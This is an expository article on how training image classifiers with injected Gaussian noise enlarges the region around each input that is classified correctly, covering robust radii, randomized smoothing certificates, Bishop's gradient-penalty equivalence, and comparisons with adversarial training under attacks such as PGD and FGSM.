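# Training with injected noise to enlarge the region a classifier gets right around each input

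## Correct-classification regions and how they are measured

Noise-augmented training is a way to make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Each training step adds fresh random noise to every example but keeps its label, so the model has to learn the right label for a neighbourhood of each input as well as for the input itself. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Such a network can label a photograph correctly and still mislabel a copy that looks identical to a human viewer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a faint pattern is added to it.

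Most of the measurements use two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and small images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger images, which networks usually take in at 224 by 224. A CIFAR-10 image consists of one number per pixel for each of three colours, 3,072 in all, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the distance between two images can be measured.

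### Regions and radii

A classifier gives a label to every point in the input space, including the great majority that look like static to a person. The decision region of a label is the set of all points that receive it. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) describe a network that computes a score f_k(x) for each label k and returns the label with the highest score. The decision boundary between neighbouring labels i and j therefore lies where f_i(x) = f_j(x).

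Suppose for a moment that an image consisted of only two numbers. The input space would be a sheet of paper, and one could colour each point by the label it receives. Take a test image of a cat that lies somewhere in the blue area, blue being the colour for "cat". The correct-classification region of that image is the connected stretch of blue around it. Now put the needle of a compass on the image and open the compass until the circle first touches another colour. The radius of that circle is the image's robust radius. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, a paper on training for large radii, write it for an input x with true label y as

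R(x, y) = inf ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y, if f(x) = y

R(x, y) = 0, if f(x) ≠ y

where "inf" means the greatest lower bound, in effect the shortest distance. An image that the classifier gets wrong has a robust radius of zero, and no correct-classification region at all.

A region can be large and still have a small robust radius. If a thin red spike reaches into the blue area and ends just short of the cat, the robust radius is tiny, however far the blue extends on every other side. The points in the spike that lie close to the cat are adversarial examples, which are inputs within some small distance ε of a correctly classified input that get a different label. They exist whenever the robust radius is smaller than ε. This definition assumes that the true label stays the same within ε, which is reasonable for changes nobody can see but not at some larger radius, where the image may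 no longer show a cat.

Real networks seem to resemble the sheet with the spike. Fawzi and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and tried to join pairs of inputs with the same label by a path that stays inside that label's region. Their algorithm starts with a straight line between the two inputs. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves its midpoint back into the region and repeats the procedure on the two halves. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, including pairs in which one member was a random image altered just enough to receive the label. This sampling suggests that the regions are connected, but they were not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept the label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

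Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, moved from testing paths to testing surfaces. For each of six ImageNet classifiers, they drew 1,000 closed loops through same-label images and tried to fill each loop with a surface that stays inside the region, moving stray points back inside where necessary. All 6,000 attempts succeeded at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. Because the surfaces could bend around obstacles, the result is weak evidence about spikes in the boundary, which could still pass very close to ordinary photographs. Decision regions also need not be connected. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) cites a 1989 proof that two layers are enough for a network to have a decision region in separate pieces, so a correct-classification region is defined as the connected part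 around the input. For most images, though, the practical problem is the nearest stretch of boundary, and enlarging the region usefully means pushing that stretch back.

### Two ways of measuring distance

The robust radius depends on how we measure the length of a perturbation δ, the list of changes to the stored numbers. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

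*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates how large a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.0 is. On the usual display scale of 0 to 255, counting each stored number as a pixel, it can change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. The ℓ∞ lengths of these perturbations range from 1, the largest possible, for the first to about 0.03 for the last. An attacker who may change every number in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps stays within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, a common limit in the literature, but can move the image an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, about 1.74. A radius is therefore hardly informative without its norm. Radii here are in ℓ2 unless the text names another norm, because ℓ2 is the norm that goes naturally with Gaussian noise.

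### The network, its noisy copies and the vote

The base classifier is the trained network itself, queried once per input. The compass picture describes its region and its robust radius. A less demanding measure of the same network is how often it gives the right label when random noise is added to the image. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) distinguishes this proportion from worst-case measures, such as whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance, or the largest distance within which none exists.

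A network can classify images correctly under most random perturbations and still misclassify almost all of them when the perturbations are chosen to cause errors. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares 229 trained models, includes a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and an accuracy of 94.85%. When the researchers randomly shifted each coordinate of the correctly classified images by up to 0.03, the network kept the right label 97.64% of the time. Under each of four attacks that searched for harmful perturbations, its accuracy fell to 0.01% or less.

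The geometry of high-dimensional noise explains much of this gap. Gaussian noise with noise level σ adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n coordinates. The squares of these numbers have an expected sum of nσ², so the typical ℓ2 length of the noise is σ√n. For CIFAR-10, where n = 3072, σ = 0.25 gives a length of about 13.9. This length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of only about 0.18. Noisy copies of an image therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere around it, and practically none lie near the image itself. At ImageNet's 224 by 224 pixels, the same σ gives a length of about 97.

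In any direction fixed in advance, however, the noise has standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate how close the nearest error is when the decision boundary is a flat plane. If σ is 0.1 and 1% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side, the plane must be 0.233 from the image, because a Gaussian variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, so the plane would be farther from the image than the typical noisy copy. On CIFAR-10 the typical length is 5.54, so a network can label 99% of noisy copies correctly even though the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the image than the typical copy.

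Ford and colleagues show slices through the input space of trained networks that look much like the flat case, although the networks' boundaries are not flat. In one CIFAR-10 example, noise of length 2.22 changed the network's label to "frog" in 0.21% of draws, and a directed search found an input with that label at distance 0.159.

The smoothed classifier is a different object from the network. It takes a vote: it returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the input, or in symbols

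g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + δ) = c) is largest, with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where N(0, σ²I) stands for Gaussian noise of level σ in every coordinate. This classifier has decision regions of its own. Whether a thin spike near x matters to the vote depends on how many noisy copies of x land in it, and few do if the spike is thin enough. Anderson and colleagues picture the effect as the smoothing out of jagged regions, which leaves more room around the inputs.

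Randomised smoothing builds such a classifier and uses the vote shares to prove that its label cannot change within a certain distance, called the certified radius. The certified radii are far shorter than the noise. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) report in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the standard procedure, which uses 100,000 noisy copies per image, can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25, that is 0.95, compared with a noise length of 13.9. Zhao points out that although the method uses random draws, it gives a worst-case radius, not a proportion.

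Noise-augmented training changes the base classifier's regions and the share of noisy copies it labels correctly. The certificates of randomised smoothing apply only to the smoothed classifier, whose output is a majority vote over the base classifier's labels for noisy copies. A base classifier that labels more of these copies correctly therefore yields a larger certified radius. But a certified radius of 0.5 around an image does not apply to the base classifier when it is queried once, without voting, and its decision boundary may be only 0.01 from that image.

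### From single radii to test scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. It measures whether each image lies inside its correct-classification region, but not how far away the boundary is. Ideally researchers would also report the robust radius of every test image, but nobody knows how to compute it for a large network, so they use bounds instead. Zhai and colleagues cite a proof that computing the radius is NP-hard for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist, and they expect the same for the ℓ2 norm.

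The first bound comes from attacks. A common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. After each step, it pulls the perturbation back within the permitted distance. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly afterwards. A successful attack proves that the robust radius is no larger than the perturbation it found. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a failed attack as leaving open whether an adversarial example will be found later. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true share of robust images, and can be well above it. Zhang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network whose training concentrated on the most damaging of several random perturbations. The same network scored 41.79% against one version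 of PGD, 33.45% against a stronger version and 0% against an attack that originated with Carlini and Wagner.

Adversarial training, the main alternative to noise-augmented training, runs an attack during training. For each example, the program searches for the perturbation of size at most γ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the model to lower the loss on that perturbed input. It chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average over training examples of max L(x + δ, y; θ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ. Noise-augmented training uses an average over random δ instead of the maximum.

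Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy because a certified radius never exceeds the robust radius, and an image without a certificate may still be robust. Certification relies on sampled votes, so a small chance of error remains, at most 0.1% per image in the settings of Cohen and colleagues. Attacks give an upper bound, but the two bounds apply to the same quantity only if both are measured on the same classifier. A table that compares the accuracy of an attacked network with the certified accuracy of a smoothed one does not meet this condition.

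Certified accuracy is a curve, with one value for each radius r. For a CIFAR-10 model with noise-augmented training and voting, both at σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues report 75% at radius 0, 60% at 0.25, 43% at 0.5, 26% at 0.75 and 0% at 1.0. To compare models whose curves cross, they use the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. The ACR equals the area under the curve. Here the area up to radius 0.75 is roughly 0.38, and the area from there to the maximum certifiable radius of 0.95 brings the total to the reported 0.416.

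ACR alone can obscure low accuracy. The same method at σ = 1.00 reaches a higher ACR, 0.458, but labels only 47% of the test images correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using ACR because easy images dominate it.

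## How noise in training moves the decision boundary

Ordinary training does little to directly control where the decision boundary runs between the training images. The loss depends only on the network's outputs at those images, so a boundary that passes close to an image adds nothing to the loss if the network still labels the image correctly with high confidence. Noise-augmented training computes the loss at noisy copies of the images.

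### The training loop

With Gaussian noise of level σ, the program repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training input x and its label y.
2. Draw a fresh noise vector δ from N(0, σ²I).
3. Pass x + δ through the network and compute the loss L(x + δ, y; θ) against the original label y.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's parameters θ, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

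Only step 2 is new compared with ordinary training. In practice the program handles a batch of inputs at once, each with its own noise. When it returns to an input on a later pass through the training set, it draws new noise, so the network practically never trains on the same noisy copy twice, or on the clean image at all. Over many steps the updates lower the average loss

J(θ) = average over training examples of E[L(x + δ, y; θ)]

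where E stands for the average over the noise. Two descriptions of the minimum of J explain what happens to the boundary. One expands the loss around the clean image and holds for small σ, while the other treats the noisy copies as a data set of their own and holds for any σ.

### Small noise as a penalty on the gradient

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, calculated what J amounts to when the noise is small. Take a network with a single output f(x), a target t and the squared error ½(f(x) − t)². For small δ, the output at the noisy input is approximately

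f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ·∇f(x) + ½ δᵀH(x)δ

Here ∇f(x), the input gradient, lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate of the input, and H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives. The next step is to put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single noise factor disappear because the noise has mean zero. Products of two different coordinates disappear because the coordinates are independent. The square of each coordinate averages σ², which leaves, up to terms of order σ⁴,

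E[½(f(x + δ) − t)²] ≈ ½(f(x) − t)² + (σ²/2)‖∇f(x)‖² + (σ²/2)(f(x) − t)Δf(x)

where Δf(x) is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ². (Bishop prints the last term with an extra factor of ½, which the expansion does not produce. The slip is harmless because the term drops out.)

The last term can be negative, so minimising this sum directly could cause trouble. Bishop's main result is that the term does not matter at the minimum. Without noise, the best possible network outputs the average target at each x, and adding noise shifts that output by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the targets, f(x) − t is therefore also of order σ², which makes the whole term of order σ⁴. This argument requires a large data set and a flexible network, but the network need not fit each individual label. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) reaches the same formula by assuming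 instead that the network fits every training label, so that f(x) − t is close to zero at each point.

The remaining objective is the ordinary loss plus (σ²/2)‖∇f(x)‖², averaged over the data. Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for such penalties on a function's derivatives.

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. For two classes, Bishop obtains the penalty (σ²/2)‖∇f‖² / (f(1 − f)), where f is the probability of one class. This equals (σ²/2) f(1 − f)‖∇a‖², where a = ln(f/(1 − f)) is the log-odds, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 where the network assigns both classes equal probability and about 0.01 where it assigns 99% to one class, so the penalty acts mainly on inputs about which the network is uncertain.

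### From a smaller gradient to a larger radius

Let m(x) be the margin at an image, meaning the score of the true label minus the highest other score, so that m = 0 on the decision boundary. If the gradient of m has length at most G everywhere between the image and the boundary, the margin cannot fall to zero within a distance shorter than m(x)/G. Hence

R(x) ≥ m(x)/G

With a margin of 0.8, the robust radius is at least 0.2 if the gradient has length 4, and at least 0.8 if it has length 1. For a linear classifier with two classes and score wᵀx + b, the gradient is w everywhere and the bound is exact. Cohen and colleagues give the distance to the boundary as |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖. Gradient lengths can be compared this way only at the same margin, because halving all of a network's scores halves both the gradient and the margin without moving the boundary.

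A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the noise penalty can rotate a decision boundary. Suppose one class sits at (1, 0.1) with target 1 and the other at (−1, −0.1) with target −1. The weights w = (0, 10) and w = (1, 0) both reproduce the targets exactly, so they have the same loss without noise. But the boundary for (0, 10) passes at a distance of 0.1 from each point, and the boundary for (1, 0) passes at a distance of 1. The second derivatives of a linear function are zero, so the noise penalty here is exactly (σ²/2)‖w‖² at every σ, which is 100 times larger for (0, 10) than for (1, 0). The penalised loss is smallest when w points along (1, 0.1). The boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the two points and about 1.005 from each, the largest distance that both can have.

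The penalty applies equally in all directions of the input space. Jacobsen and colleagues question whether this is the best use of the noise, because real data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and in high dimension Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to that surface. If CIFAR-10 images lay near a surface of 30 dimensions, only about 1% of the noise's squared length would run along it. They therefore project the noise onto the surface, and show that the penalty then applies only to the part of the gradient along the surface. In their experiments on curved surfaces in three dimensions, noise adapted to the surface improved generalisation compared with ordinary Gaussian noise. Their aim was accuracy on new data, though. The choice is less obvious for the robust radius, because the nearest stretch of boundary may lie off the surface, in a direction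 where projected noise imposes no penalty.

Recent papers apply the same expansion beyond Bishop's setting. *PRISM* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to some of a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words, and finds that the linear and cross terms cancel there too. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) uses impulse noise, which overwrites randomly chosen pixels. Because these changes do not average to zero, a first-order term remains. The paper bounds this term by a penalty on the gradient and the second-order term by the sharpest curvature of the loss. These upper bounds support a weaker claim than Bishop's equivalence. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also considers noise at the hidden layers, where noise from one layer passes into the next.

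### Why the expansion fails at larger noise levels

The expansion approximates a network's output from its slope and curvature at the clean image, so it holds only while the noisy copies stay close enough to that image. Cohen and colleagues' experiments use noise levels from 0.12 to 1.00, which are too large for the approximation to hold.

If the output and the target both lie between 0 and 1, the squared error ½(f − t)² cannot exceed 0.5. Suppose the input gradient at some image has length 5, the slope of an output that falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.1. The penalty (σ²/2) × 25 is 0.00125 at σ = 0.01, which is plausible, but it is 0.78 at σ = 0.25 and 12.5 at σ = 1.00, both above the largest possible loss.

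Noise vectors are very long in high dimensions, and Cohen and colleagues observe that, at moderately high σ, natural images and their noisy copies occupy practically separate parts of the input space. A network trained only on clean images therefore need not label the noisy ones correctly. By the same reasoning, training only on noisy images provides hardly any direct information about the network's slope at the clean ones.

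### The best classifier for blurred data

The alternative is to forget the clean image and look at the pairs that the training program actually presents. Each consists of a noisy input z = x + δ and a label y, and many different clean inputs could have produced the same z. Let πₖ be the frequency of class k and pₖ(x) the density of its clean inputs. The density of its noisy inputs is

qₖ(z) = ∫ pₖ(x) φ(z − x) dx

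where φ is the density of the Gaussian noise. This operation, a convolution, spreads every clean input into a Gaussian cloud, much as a blur filter spreads every point of light in a photograph. Among the noisy inputs at z, the share that carry label k is

P(k | z) = πₖqₖ(z) / Σⱼ πⱼqⱼ(z)

With q(z) for the density of all noisy inputs together, the average cross-entropy loss is

J = ∫ q(z) [ −Σₖ P(k | z) ln fₖ(z) ] dz

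where fₖ(z) is the probability that the network assigns to label k. If the network is flexible enough to produce any output at any z, one can minimise the bracket separately at each point. It is smallest when fₖ(z) = P(k | z). The network's label at z is then the most frequent label among the noisy inputs there, and no other classifier makes fewer errors on noisy copies. The boundary between labels i and j runs where πᵢqᵢ(z) = πⱼqⱼ(z). Nothing in this derivation requires σ to be small.

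Before Bishop's paper, Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) showed in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data* that a network trained with noise learns the average target given the noisy input. When the training data cover the input space, they write this average as the convolution of the clean target with the noise density, which turns a jump from 0 to 1 into a smooth S-shaped curve.

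Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, also assume that training finds the best classifier for the noisy data, and they express the label probability as a convolution of the clean probability with the noise. That expression is correct only where clean inputs are equally dense. In general, the formula for P(k | z) weights each possible origin x by the density of clean inputs at x. This weighting affects the boundary because it can enlarge a common class's region and shrink a rare one's.

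The blurred-data account also explains why noise-augmented training suits a classifier that votes over noisy copies of an input. The vote depends on the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy correctly. To connect the training loss to this probability, Cohen and colleagues first replace the network's hard choice of label with the probabilities it assigns. They then use the fact that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The negative of the training loss is therefore a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability for the true label. Lowering the loss raises this bound, but the network that maximizes the bound may not maximize the average probability. For example, if the network assigns 0.9 to the true label on 90% of the noisy copies and 0.001 on the rest, the average probability is 0.81, whose negative logarithm is 0.21, but the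 training loss is 0.79. About 0.69 of that loss comes from the 10% of copies with low probability, which would hardly affect the vote.

Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell when the levels of training noise and smoothing noise differed, and that too little training noise seemed to do more damage than too much. One might expect a mismatch to hurt, since the best classifier for one level of smoothing need not be the best for another. Pal and Sulam instead measured the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, some training noise always helped, but the best level was not always equal to the smoothing noise.

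### Two classes on a line

The smallest example has one input coordinate and two training points, with class A at 0 and class B at 1. A classifier labels everything below some threshold A and everything above it B. On clean data, any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies both points correctly, so a threshold of 0.01 does as well as one of 0.5, even though it gives the point at 0 a robust radius of only 0.01.

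Bishop's gradient penalty does not settle the matter. A function that is flat at 0 and at 1 and drops steeply at 0.01 pays no penalty at either training point. The blurred densities do settle it. With noise of level σ, the two points become two Gaussian bells, and the boundary z lies where their weighted heights are equal:

πA exp(−z²/2σ²) = πB exp(−(z − 1)²/2σ²)

Taking logarithms gives ln(πA/πB) = (2z − 1)/(2σ²), and therefore

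z = 0.5 + σ² ln(πA/πB)

If the classes are equally frequent, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 0.5 for every positive σ. Each point then has a robust radius of 0.5, the largest that both can have at once. If A makes up 75% of the data, the threshold moves towards B as the noise increases:

| Noise level σ | Best threshold | Robust radius of A | Robust radius of B |
|---|---|---|---|
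| 0.10 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.489 |
| 0.25 | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.431 |
| 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| 0.65 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.036 |
| 0.75 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 0 |

At σ = 0.50, a threshold of 0.5 would mislabel 15.9% of the noisy copies of each class. The best threshold, 0.775, mislabels only 6.1% of A's copies but 32.6% of B's. Because A is three times as frequent, the overall error falls to 12.7%. Once σ exceeds about 0.67, the threshold lies beyond 1 and the classifier labels B's own point as A. Clean accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, even though training has fully minimized its objective. In real data a class consists of many points, and its region can grow or shrink for other reasons too, including what Pal and Sulam call interference distance, the distance between separate pieces of the region.

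The example also shows why a small gradient is weak evidence of a large radius. With equal frequencies, the log-odds for A are (1 − 2z)/(2σ²). At A's point, they equal 8 with a slope of size 16 when σ = 0.25, and 2 with a slope of size 4 when σ = 0.50. Doubling the noise makes the network's output four times less steep, but it also divides the log-odds there by four, so the boundary stays at 0.5.

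### Finite data and single noise draws

A real training set is finite, so the blurred distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each training input. The best classifier for this mixture gives each training input xᵢ the weight exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) at a point z, adds up the weights for each label, and chooses the label with the largest total. As σ falls, the nearest training input outweighs all the others, and the classifier approaches the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives z the label of the closest training input.

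In high dimensions, the clouds of noisy copies may barely overlap, even at the noise levels used for certification. Suppose that two training images with different labels are 10 apart and σ is 0.25. The best boundary between them is 5 from each, or 20 standard deviations, and practically no noisy copy crosses it. For this pair alone, a classifier could achieve a radius of 5 around each image, far more than randomised smoothing can certify at this noise level. But a rule that follows individual training images so closely tends to label new photographs poorly. The network has to find patterns that carry over to new images, and its architecture and the course of training influence where the boundary runs between the clouds. The blurred-data account therefore describes what the objective favours more reliably than it predicts the boundary of a particular network. Reed and colleagues cite a result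 by Holmström and Koistinen that, under suitable conditions, the error function with noise approaches the true one as the number of samples grows and the noise shrinks.

Training uses one draw of noise per step, whereas the theory averages over all draws. The gradient is correct on average, but a single draw still contains the linear term that averages to zero in Bishop's calculation. That term is proportional to σ and the penalty to σ², so when σ is small, the linear term can affect a step much more than the penalty does. Reed and colleagues point out that training with noise therefore needs many more presentations of the data.

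For one kind of network, they found a way to average over the noise without sampling. It has a single hidden layer, a linear output and hidden units that respond along a Gaussian S-curve. Averaging such a network's output over noise is equivalent to replacing the weights w of each hidden unit by

w / √(1 + σ²‖w‖²)

and scaling the unit's threshold by the same factor. A very steep unit with ‖w‖ = 100 is reduced to about 10 at σ = 0.1. The unit's transition stays where it was but becomes more gradual. On a test network, the formula took a few seconds, whereas averaging 2,000 noisy copies at each point of a grid took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time. The equivalence does not carry over exactly to networks with several layers, so training has to rely on random draws.

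Random draws rarely reach far into the tails of the noise. In the two-point example with equal frequencies and σ = 0.05, a threshold of 0.3 is six standard deviations from A, so only about one noisy copy of A in a billion crosses it. A run with a million draws would almost certainly contain no error, even though the theoretically optimal threshold is 0.5. Correcting errors on noisy copies therefore moves the boundary only until it is a few σ from each training point. Any movement beyond that depends on the loss function and the network.

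Training with noise and training with a gradient penalty can change a network differently even when both have the same minimum. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyses a single training step in two-layer networks. The update to the first layer consists mainly of two simple parts, one that follows the network's current errors and one that follows the direction in which the data vary most. Input noise can strengthen the first part, while an explicit penalty on the input gradient can strengthen the second. This is consistent with Bishop's equivalence, which concerns the minimum at small σ. But practical training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, so the two methods could leave the boundary in different places.

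No formula gives the effective penalty for deep networks at large σ. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes measuring such effects with a method called gradient matching. Regularisation makes the actual weight updates deviate from the gradients of the plain loss, and the method estimates the hidden penalty from that deviation. It recovered the quadratic penalty on weights that is known to result from stopping training early. The method works for arbitrary networks, so researchers could use it to check how well the gradient penalty still describes input noise at levels where Bishop's expansion no longer holds.

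## What noise training gains against worst-case perturbations without voting

Training with noise lowers the share of noisy copies that the base classifier mislabels. But an attacker looks for the nearest misclassified input, and random noise seldom points toward it. For a network that classifies each input once, without noise, the gain against an attacker therefore depends on how much the lower error rate under noise increases the distance to the decision boundary.

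### The √d gap

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is a flat plane at distance r. A perturbation perpendicular to the plane reaches it at length r. A random perturbation runs almost parallel to the plane, because in d dimensions the component of a random unit vector in any fixed direction has a typical size of only 1/√d. It must therefore have a length of about r√d to cross the plane. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this relation for classifiers with flat boundaries. The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derives the same scaling for Gaussian noise and for uniform noise in other norms.

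An attacker who may search only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions falls between random noise and a full attack. The shortest successful perturbation in that subspace is about √(d/m) times r, the shortest length when the attacker can search all d dimensions. When m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so a network can tolerate very large random noise and still fail when an attacker controls a small fraction of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Even at m = 0.01d, the average length they measured was within 10% of the prediction.

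Curvature of the boundary can change these results considerably. Fawzi and colleagues measure it by finding, for each boundary point and each side, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays within that side. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. Their proof carries over to curved boundaries if that radius is at least 5d/m times r. For random noise on CIFAR-10, where m = 1, this condition requires a radius more than 15,000 times r.

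A CIFAR-10 image with a robust radius of 0.233, under noise of level σ = 0.1, shows why the condition is so strict. If the boundary is flat, 1% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side. If the correct-classification region is a ball of radius 50, about 77% do. If the wrong label occupies a ball of radius 50 and the right label everything else, fewer than one in ten million do. A sphere of radius 50 curves very gently, since the space of CIFAR-10 images measures only 55 from corner to corner. But a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the image, almost entirely parallel to the boundary, and over that distance the sphere departs from a flat plane by 5.54²/(2 × 50), or about 0.31, which is more than the robust radius.

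Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of real networks' decision boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries with two different classes meet. But the boundaries could still curve in directions the slices don't show, and the curvature the researchers estimated from the slices met the condition at m = 0.001d but not at m = 1.

### From an error rate to a distance

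For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise fixes the distance exactly. If a share μ of the noisy copies at level σ receives a wrong label, Ford and colleagues place the boundary at

r = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. At σ = 0.1 the formula gives:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
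| 10% | 0.128 |
| 1% | 0.233 |
| 0.1% | 0.309 |
| 0.01% | 0.372 |
| 0.0001% | 0.475 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary only a third farther out. Another tenfold cut adds a fifth. A distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of about one in 3.5 million, too low to reach by correcting errors on random draws.

At a fixed error rate, r is proportional to σ, but the error rate rises when σ does. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels and tested each at its own level. Accuracy on noisy test images was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. For an image with these average error rates, a flat boundary would be at a distance of 0.098, 0.113 and 0.078, so the largest noise level gives the shortest distance. Error rates vary widely between images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 60% of the test images had an error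 rate below 0.1%, which corresponds to a distance of more than 0.309.

The formula is only an estimate when the boundary is not flat. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 could also come from a spherical boundary about 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 image, or from a spike that ends right beside it. (For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee.) The formula errs in both directions in two of the examples that Ford and colleagues illustrate. For the CIFAR-10 image with the nearby "frog" label, the formula at σ = 0.04 gives 0.115, less than the 0.159 at which the search succeeded. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which would fit an error rate ten times the measured one.) In a picture of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula puts that label about 0.25 away, and a search aimed at it succeeded at 0.189.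 A search for any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the formula's figure, and a flat boundary at that distance would cause 38% of the noisy copies to be misclassified.

### Networks trained with noise under attack

Ford and colleagues then tested how training affects both quantities. For each test image, they looked for the noise level at which the network mislabeled 1% of the noisy copies, and they used PGD to find the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on noise, drawing a new noise level between 0 and 0.4 each time. For CIFAR-10, they also included a publicly released, adversarially trained network.

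Most images lay close to the flat-boundary line. Both noise-augmented and adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest error and the noise level the network tolerated, but noise-augmented training increased the tolerated noise more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network also departed furthest from the line, with its nearest errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. These results would be expected if adversarial training pushes back the nearest stretch of boundary, while noise-augmented training mostly corrects the stretches that noisy copies reach.

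In a separate test with 100 steps of PGD, training with noise again improved accuracy under attack, but adversarial training improved it more. Ford and colleagues call the gain from noise moderate and present it as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are connected, not as a new defence.

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, had made a much stronger case for noise. They trained small convolutional networks on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss once and changes every input value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. In one test they increased ε until the predicted label changed. The average perturbation needed, as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, was 0.202 for an undefended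 network, 0.226 after adversarial training on FGSM examples, and 0.440 after noise-augmented training.

Taken at face value, noise more than doubled the distance and easily beat adversarial training. However, FGSM explores a single direction, so the distances it finds can be far greater than the robust radius. Zantedeschi and colleagues did use stronger attacks, including DeepFool, which searches step by step for the smallest successful perturbation, and the attack by Carlini and Wagner. But they computed those perturbations on a different, undefended network and then applied them to the defended ones. An attacker with access to the defended network could do better. Even in this easier test, the benefit on CIFAR-10 depended on the attack:

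| Attack computed on another network | No defence | Noise-augmented training | FGSM adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.55% | 59.96% | 51.94% |
| Random step, then FGSM | 57.22% | 71.93% | 63.25% |
| DeepFool | 77.76% | 76.80% | 71.17% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 77.79% | 76.61% | 71.02% |

Noise-augmented training scored higher than FGSM training in every row, but against the two stronger attacks it did slightly worse than no defence.

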